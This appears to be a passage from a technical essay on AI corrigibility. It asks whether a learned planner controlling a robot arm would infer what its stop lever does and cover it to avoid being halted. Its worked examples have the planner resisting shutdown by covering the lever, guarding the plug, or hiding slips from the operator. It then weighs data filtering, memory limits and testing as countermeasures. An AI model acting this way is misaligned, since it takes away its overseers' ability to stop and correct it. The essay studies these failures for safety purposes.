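The arm can obtain the full 6.0 without a concept of a person. If the technician were replaced with a strain gauge that opens the relay whenever the tray is cracked, waiting would still be worth 6.0, even though the gauge has no preferences. The planner benefits from the correlation between the cutoff and the crack, which a world model can learn like any other correlation.

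To learn whether the cutoff is useful, the model needs data on what happens without it. Suppose the log contains 100 occasions on which the arm waited, with 60 slides worth 10 each and 40 halts worth 0. The log gives the right average for waiting, 6.0, but it contains no slides with a cracked tray, because the technician stopped them all, and so it has no evidence that her presses were useful. A model trained on this log may predict that every slide is worth 10, including those she would have stopped. The planner would then expect 10 from sliding the tray with the lever covered and 6.0 from waiting, so it would cover the lever if the penalty for doing so were less than 4.

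The missing evidence could come from days when the technician was away for unrelated reasons. About 40% of the slides on those days would break the tray, and the model could learn that acting without her is worth 2.8. A simulator or recordings of other benches might also supply such cases. The same gap between observing a variable and setting it arose for the lever.

A planner can also apply a learned correlation to the wrong person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the car had seen only adults press the switch, and had learned that presses coincide with bad driving, it might wait for the toddler's decision too. A car whose model represented what a passenger knows about driving could treat the toddler differently before seeing a toddler press the switch.

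### Neth's objections

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that even a robot that models the human may have reasons not to defer. Neth's first objection is that the robot may not value learning. The result in the off-switch game resembles a theorem by I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

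Neth points out that designers might want agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such an agent can prefer to avoid evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real system would at best approximate it. A system that assigns any probability to updating incorrectly should refuse free information in some situations.

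This objection is weaker against a planner that only compares learned averages. If its world model correctly predicts an average of 6.0 for waiting and 2.8 for acting, the planner waits, without needing to represent how its beliefs will change. Neth's second objection, that the robot may not expect to learn the human's true preferences, applies more directly to this planner.

In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. But she might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the answer Rob hears is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by booking without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

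The arm can tolerate many more mistakes. Let *G* be the gains from acting, weighted by their probabilities, and *L* the losses, weighted in the same way. Acting is worth G − L and waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, so waiting is better than acting if

ε < L / (G + L).

For Rob, *G* is 40.5 and *L* is only 0.5. For the arm they are 6.0 and 3.2, so waiting is better than acting as long as the technician is wrong less than about 35% of the time. Neth notes that at any error rate above zero, waiting can fail if Rob is made confident enough that booking is right. With the technician's flawless log, where every recorded slide is worth 10, the model may estimate *L* as 0, and then the planner has no reason to wait even for a perfect technician.

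Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning, because a robot that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer. At ε = 2%, asking and obeying is worth slightly less than 40, while asking and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would make the same booking whatever Alice said. Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer if his prior is reasonable, but designers would then have to specify a good prior, which is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward. He also doubts that designers could restore deference by giving the AI a deliberately inaccurate model of human psychology, because a wrong model can itself cause failures to defer.

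Another option is to reward the planner directly for keeping its off switch working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a set of utilities that it says are sufficient for corrigibility, meaning roughly that the AI accepts correction and shutdown. It defines the switch as functional in a state if waiting and then receiving an "off" reply leads to the AI being off. A planner could check this by simulating a lowered lever and seeing whether the motors stop, without any information about why someone might lower it.

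### How an operator responds to a blocked lever

A planner that models presses as chance events also mispredicts what happens after it interferes with the lever. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. By this definition the technician is an agent and the weak spring is not, because a cover over the lever changes what she does next but not how the spring pushes.

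Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice that can choose to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, or 70%. If someone changed the set-up so that the cheese was on the right only 10% of the time, a model that had only recorded that the mouse chooses right would predict a 30% success rate. A mouse that knew about the change would choose left and still succeed 70% of the time.

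The arm's planner makes the same mistake as the model of the mouse. At the usual hazard rate of 0.05, it expects the arm to place 14.6 parts if it covers the lever and 12.2 if it doesn't. Suppose the technician still wants to stop the arm with probability 0.05 per step, but unplugs the motors when she finds the lever covered. Covering the lever then uses up three steps without preventing a stop, so the arm places only 9.5 parts on average. The planner still resists being stopped, but because it has no concept of the operator, its resistance is ineffective and probably easy for the technician to notice.

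The planner could learn from such failures. After enough recordings of covered levers and pulled plugs, its model would predict that covering the lever doesn't prevent the halt. It might then leave the lever alone, or guard the plug as well. Leike and colleagues' experiments show that trial and error can partly replace a concept of an opponent. In one of their environments, an agent chooses between two boxes while a hidden opponent predicts the agent's next choice from its past ones and uses the prediction against it. One algorithm, A2C, learned to choose unpredictably and did almost as well as possible, while another, Rainbow, ended up with a poor strategy. Both could keep trying after many losses, but an arm halted for good would not get another attempt.

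In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981; also in *The intentional stance*) imagines Martians who can predict from physics alone the exact finger movements of a stockbroker as he phones in an order for 500 shares. They would still miss that indefinitely many other movements could have served the same purpose. The technician can likewise halt the planner with the lever, the plug or the fuse box, or ask a colleague to do it. A model that represented her goal could predict that she would try another way if one were blocked. The Martians could also get the right answer by rerunning their calculation with the lever covered, but a network trained on camera images has neither their exact physics nor a representation of her goal.

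The planner also has no variable for what the technician believes. In *MILE*'s model, she decides whether to intervene partly by what she expects the robot to do, so a planner with that model could search for actions that mislead her. A planner with only a hazard rate can't plan to mislead her, but it might arrive at similar behaviour through correlations. Yin and colleagues' operator took over when the hand had visibly lost its grip. If slips on the far side of an object had led to fewer interventions, a planner that minimised the predicted intervention rate could have come to prefer grips that hid slips from the operator. They report no such behaviour, and their robot's better results with the pedal disabled suggest that it did drop things less often.

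## Whether leaving people out of the domain removes the inference

Developers choose what a planner learns about, and some AI safety researchers want them to leave people out. Their reasons concern deception and auditing, and have little to do with switches. To keep a planner from predicting its own halt, developers would have to leave out something other than people, and the planner might learn about it anyway.

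### The case for avoiding human models

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that auditing an AI's designs gives better evidence of their quality if the AI has no model of what people approve of. Suppose engineers want an AI to design a city's transit system, and they audit it by running it on invented city data and inspecting the designs. If the AI has a model of human approval, its designs may look good only because it aimed for approval. Similarly, a high mark is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student studied past exams instead of the subject. Leaving out human models doesn't solve the problem completely, because engineers who keep debugging a system until its designs look right are also selecting for their own approval, though more weakly.

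Their second argument is that a bug, such as an objective with the wrong sign, could do more harm in a system that represents what people care about. Such a system would also be better at finding its operators' weak points, and outsiders could make threats against the values it protects. Kumar and Garrabrant also speculate that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that it might contain parts that pursue their own goals, although they think human models make such parts only slightly more likely.

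They also concede four difficulties:

- It is unclear how to get from a system that only proves theorems or builds molecules to a better future.
- Most tasks contain some information about people. A transit system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about its designer.
- Without a model of what people mean, someone has to write the objective out in full, and written objectives usually omit something that matters.
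- Imitating human thinking may simply be the best way to perform well at some tasks.

The robot arm has an incomplete objective. Its designers wrote "one point per part" but left out that they wanted the arm not to touch its lever.

Rohin Shah, who also doubted that anyone could build Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, objects that avoiding human models means giving up some human oversight. People can judge only an AI's results, or they can judge its reasoning as well. Feedback on reasoning contains a lot of information about how people think, so an AI that learns from it will also learn about people. Shah expects oversight of reasoning to reduce the risk considerably. He accepts that a somewhat superhuman system confined to science and engineering probably couldn't trick anyone, because it would know too little about people. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more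 resources, and could then learn about people quickly.

Garrabrant has since shifted his emphasis to what an inspector can detect. He thinks it may be possible to tell whether a system is thinking about people at all, but much harder to tell whether a system that models people is using that model to manipulate them. He and Shah agree that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, and that building useful AI without human models is unlikely to succeed. They disagree mainly about how well oversight can work.

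Garrabrant's dividing line is in the wrong place for the lever, because "the lever goes down, the relay opens, the arm stops" is ordinary physics. Someone inspecting the planner for thoughts about people would find none, even while the arm planned to cover its lever. A person reading the plan would notice the three steps for covering it. In this case, the designers could then subtract points whenever the lever is covered. This wouldn't teach the planner about them, because a cover is a physical object and the planner can learn that it lowers the score without learning who dislikes it.

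Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that a system without human models would overlook its off-switch. They mention interruption only once, when they list safely interruptible agents among existing approaches that need no human model. Those agents ignore interruptions because of how they learn, and may still be able to predict what the off-switch does.

### Which link each restriction cuts

Developers can restrict a planner's domain in at least five ways, which affect the four links between the lever and the arm differently.

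| Restriction | Link it cuts | What can restore the link |
|---|---|---|
| No people in the data | None | – |
| No switches, and none of the robot's power hardware, in the data | Lever to circuit, circuit to motors | Clips the filter missed, general physics, a halt at work |
| A fixed list of state variables without the lever | Lever in the state | A listed variable that changes with the lever |
| Training only in a simulator without a cutoff | Lever to circuit, circuit to motors | Further training on the real robot |
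| A limit on model size or memory | Whichever link improves predictions least for the memory it needs | Data in which that link matters more |

All four links in the inference are physical, so removing people from the domain breaks none of them. It can still accidentally change what the arm does. Suppose a technician's hand causes 95% of the lever's falls, and the developers delete every row of the log in which her hand is visible. The rows after she steps away remain, and from these the model learns that commands do nothing while the lever is down. But most of the falls are gone from the log, so the estimated hazard rate drops from 0.05 to about 0.0026 per step. The planner's expected output is now 19.5 parts if it leaves the lever alone and 16.9 if it covers it, so it leaves the lever alone. The model still predicts the lever's effect correctly and underestimates only how often it falls.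 Unfiltered logs from the workplace would correct that estimate.

Developers could delete every clip that shows a switch and every view of the arm's cables and cabinet. They can't delete the information about how commands move the arm, because the planner needs it to place parts. The planner may also be able to use general physics to work out what the deleted clips would have shown. A clip of a lamp going out when a wire comes loose demonstrates the same principle as an open relay, and a filter for switches wouldn't target it.

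If the model's state is a fixed list of variables giving the positions of the gripper, the tray and the parts, the model cannot represent the lever. It would still learn from a log of commands that the arm stops responding at a rate of 0.05 per step, and the planner would correctly compute an expected 12.2 parts.

The planner might also find a way to avoid the halt. Suppose the arm sometimes knocked the cover onto the lever during data collection. A model with a memory of past gripper positions could learn that the arm keeps working after a certain three-step detour. The planner would then take the detour to get the 14.6 parts, even though it has no variable for the lever or the cover. A model with no memory couldn't learn this, because nothing in its state would record the detour once the gripper had moved away. A short list also prevents the planner from accounting for other unlisted objects,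 such as a box that someone leaves in the arm's path.

**A simulator without a cutoff.** Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated (automatically created) virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Such an environment would also contain no cutoffs unless somebody built them. Any levers in it would do nothing, which would weaken the inference more than having no levers. A planner that starts with a uniform prior over the share of levers that stop a machine, then sees 100 that don't, should put the probability that the next one does at (0 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 1%. Covering the lever in a 20-step task is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 56%. Training only in such an environment therefore strongly suppresses the inference, as long as the planner learns nothing from the real world.

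### Limiting the model's memory

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use a memory limit to keep part of the world out of an agent's plans. Their agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), shares a room with a human operator, and no information can leave while the door is shut. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

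BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to leave the room first. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so gaining power outside can't increase them.

BoMAI has to learn this, and its experience fits two hypotheses. Its reward might be the number the operator types, or it might be the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with that cell, both hypotheses make the same predictions, just as the hypotheses that the lever was connected and that it was disconnected did while a bracket held it up. But under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the cell.

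Cohen and colleagues break the tie with a prior. Each world model gets unlimited memory for calculations between episodes but only ℓ cells for calculations during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. A model in which rewards depend on events outside the room presumably needs more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, because it has to keep track of those events while it predicts the rewards.

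They prove that, as β approaches 0, so does the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to models in which its current rewards depend on its effects outside. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The room really is sealed, and nobody tampers with the computer.
- The true environment is among BoMAI's hypotheses, which makes the agent far too demanding for any real computer.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which rewards do depend on outside effects needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption.

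The theorem is also about what happens eventually, so it gives no date by which the agent is safe.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a later version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) collected successful neural-network agents for ten simulated control tasks. They used the width of each network's widest hidden layer as a rough measure of its memory. Tasks with two to four state variables needed widths of 8 to 24, and the two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. Bigger environments seem to need bigger networks, but the fourfold difference between the two 24-variable tasks must come from something other than the number of variables. Cohen and colleagues say they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

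Even if the assumption holds, this memory limit doesn't remove the halt from the model, because BoMAI has to model the room accurately, including its door. The safety argument depends on the agent knowing that an open door means no more reward. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn this before it knows much about the outside world, and suggest that the human mentor who chooses its actions in exploratory episodes could easily teach it. An agent that has learned this also has a reason to keep the door shut, since its rewards are never negative. If it earns 0.5 per step, it loses 30 points by opening the door with 60 steps left. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may seek power inside the room, and aim to keep its ambitions from extending outside it.

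They also point out that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without observing it. BoMAI's design allows this as long as the agent sees no way to gain reward through the outside world.

If the arm's world model had limited memory, it would probably lose the technician before the lever. The lever's position takes one bit to store and predicts whether any command will work. A model of the technician's habits takes far more memory and helps only to predict when the lever will fall. A lever that never moved in training is an exception, because including it would not improve the model's predictions.

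### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Filtering can work well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. A word list flagged every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest version of the filter deleted them all, and a milder version used a classifier to restore some harmless ones in the final stage of training. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on questions where they couldn't compare possible answers. The researchers saw no decline on unrelated tests, including one of everyday physical common sense.

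The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. But when given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it and did well. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a model that never learned something in training may still get it from a search tool.

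Other work is more cautious about filtering:

- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that good labels are hard to obtain at scale, and that filtering fails when developers find only half of the harmful examples. It favours methods that steer the unwanted knowledge into one part of the network during training, so that developers can delete that part afterwards.
- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) observes that unwanted content often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents also removes useful material.
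- *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even after perfect filtering, the remaining safe data can help a model learn the removed task, and questions whether missing information alone explains O'Brien and colleagues' result.

All of this concerns language models, but some of it should carry over to physical world models. Switches are hard to filter out of video for the reason *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes. A ten-minute cooking video may contain one second in which somebody turns off a mixer. Deleting the whole video loses ten minutes of pouring, stirring and falling objects, while cutting only that second requires a label for every second of video in the collection.

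Filtering would probably work less well for switches than O'Brien and colleagues' success suggests. Their questions were largely about facts that a model can't work out from general knowledge, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. But the effect of an open relay on a motor follows from more general facts about electricity, which have to stay in the data if the planner is to know any electrical physics.

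*Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that language models of that time could infer a withheld fact from hints scattered across many training documents. One model identified an unnamed city as Paris, although no document named it. Another was given only single coin flips in training and could then state whether the coin was biased. Clips of loose wires, dead lamps and motionless motors are similarly scattered hints. It is less certain that a video model would combine them, because language models start with a great deal of general knowledge. The video generators that Kang and colleagues tested did combine events that had appeared only separately in training, but those events were visible collisions.

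The result about supplied passages has a counterpart in planning, because a planner's input includes what its camera has just recorded. If a technician lowers a lever on the next bench and the arm there stops, a model that can use its recent input might predict that lowering its own lever would stop its own arm, even if its training data contained no switches and its weights never change.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond removal by training models on biology documents that another AI had rewritten to be false. This often increased the models' scores on the questions about dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test. A simulator full of levers that do nothing is also an attempt to teach something false, and it could have a similar side effect. A model that has learned to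 track 100 useless levers will already have a precise representation of levers when it meets one that works.

### Physics that the designers did not consider

A filter or a list of variables covers only the routes by which its designers expect information to arrive. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The search tried many ways of connecting transistors on a reconfigurable board and kept those with the best output. Some of the winning circuits worked as radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers rather than generating their own.

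A list of variables without the lever could fail in the same way. The sensors in the arm's joints might register the slight jolt when the relay opens, or a loose contact might make the supply voltage dip just before a fall. If either reading is on the list, a trained model can use it to predict the halt, even though its designers thought they had left the lever out.

Bird and Layzell's search tested every circuit on real hardware, so a circuit could benefit from radio waves even though nothing in the search represented them. A planner that compares rollouts can exploit only what its world model has learned. Their experiment is therefore more like a system that learns by trial and error on a real robot than like such a planner.

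### Learning from a halt at work

Many planners keep learning after deployment, and a single halt can then undo a restriction. Take the planner from the simulator that gives its lever a 1% chance of stopping the arm. One afternoon the technician lowers the lever while the arm is working, and the next command produces no movement. If a working arm again ignores 1% of commands, the probability that the lever stops the arm rises to

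0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 50%.

After a second failed command, the probability is 99%. The planner can do nothing about this halt, but once somebody raises the lever again, the planner will cover it at the start of the next 20-step task. A neural network may need more examples than this ideal reasoner, although Nagabandi and colleagues trained world models to adapt from a few moments of experience. If fifty arms send their logs to one shared model, all fifty can learn from a halt on any one of them.

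Developers could prevent this by freezing the model and limiting how much recent video it receives, or by logging null actions for every halted step. But with a frozen model, the planner can't adapt to a worn joint or a new type of part. Logging null actions works only if developers do it for every halt on every robot.

### What it costs to leave out the power supply

Leaving the power supply out of a robot's world model also makes the robot worse at its job. Suppose a battery-powered cart carries parts across a factory. A shift is long enough for 60 trips, the battery lasts for 40, and recharging takes as long as five trips. If the planner models the battery, the cart recharges once and completes 55 trips. Otherwise, it completes 40 and then stops in the aisle with a load on board.

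Customers will want the first cart, so its developers have a commercial reason to include the battery. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly worry that systems without human models may not be competitive. Once the cart's model has learned that the wheels don't respond to commands when the battery is empty, it has the second half of the chain from lever to motor and lacks only the connection between the switch and the power.

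Holtman's counterfactual planning avoids much of this drawback, because the cart could have a complete model of its battery and still plan as if nobody would ever press its stop button.

### What testing can rule out

A developer who has restricted a planner's domain will want to check that the restriction worked. Suppose the arm goes through 300 test tasks and never touches the lever. If it covers the lever with probability *p* per task, independently each time, the chance of 300 clean tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

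p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For an arm that does 100 tasks a day, a rate just below this limit still means about one covered lever per day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

The same arithmetic applies to checking the data. If the training set has a million clips and an inspector finds no switch in 300 chosen at random, up to about 10,000 clips could still show a switch. In the earlier example, recordings of only ten similar levers were enough for the 83% estimate.

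These limits hold only for conditions like those of the test. Covering the lever isn't worthwhile within 14 steps, so a developer could run a million tests on tasks of that length without a failure, then give the same arm a 20-step task and watch it cover the lever every time. Its world model would have predicted the halt correctly throughout the tests, so checking the rollouts could have revealed the problem before the task changed. That check applies only to the model as it was when tested, and a planner that is still learning may have a different model after its next halt.
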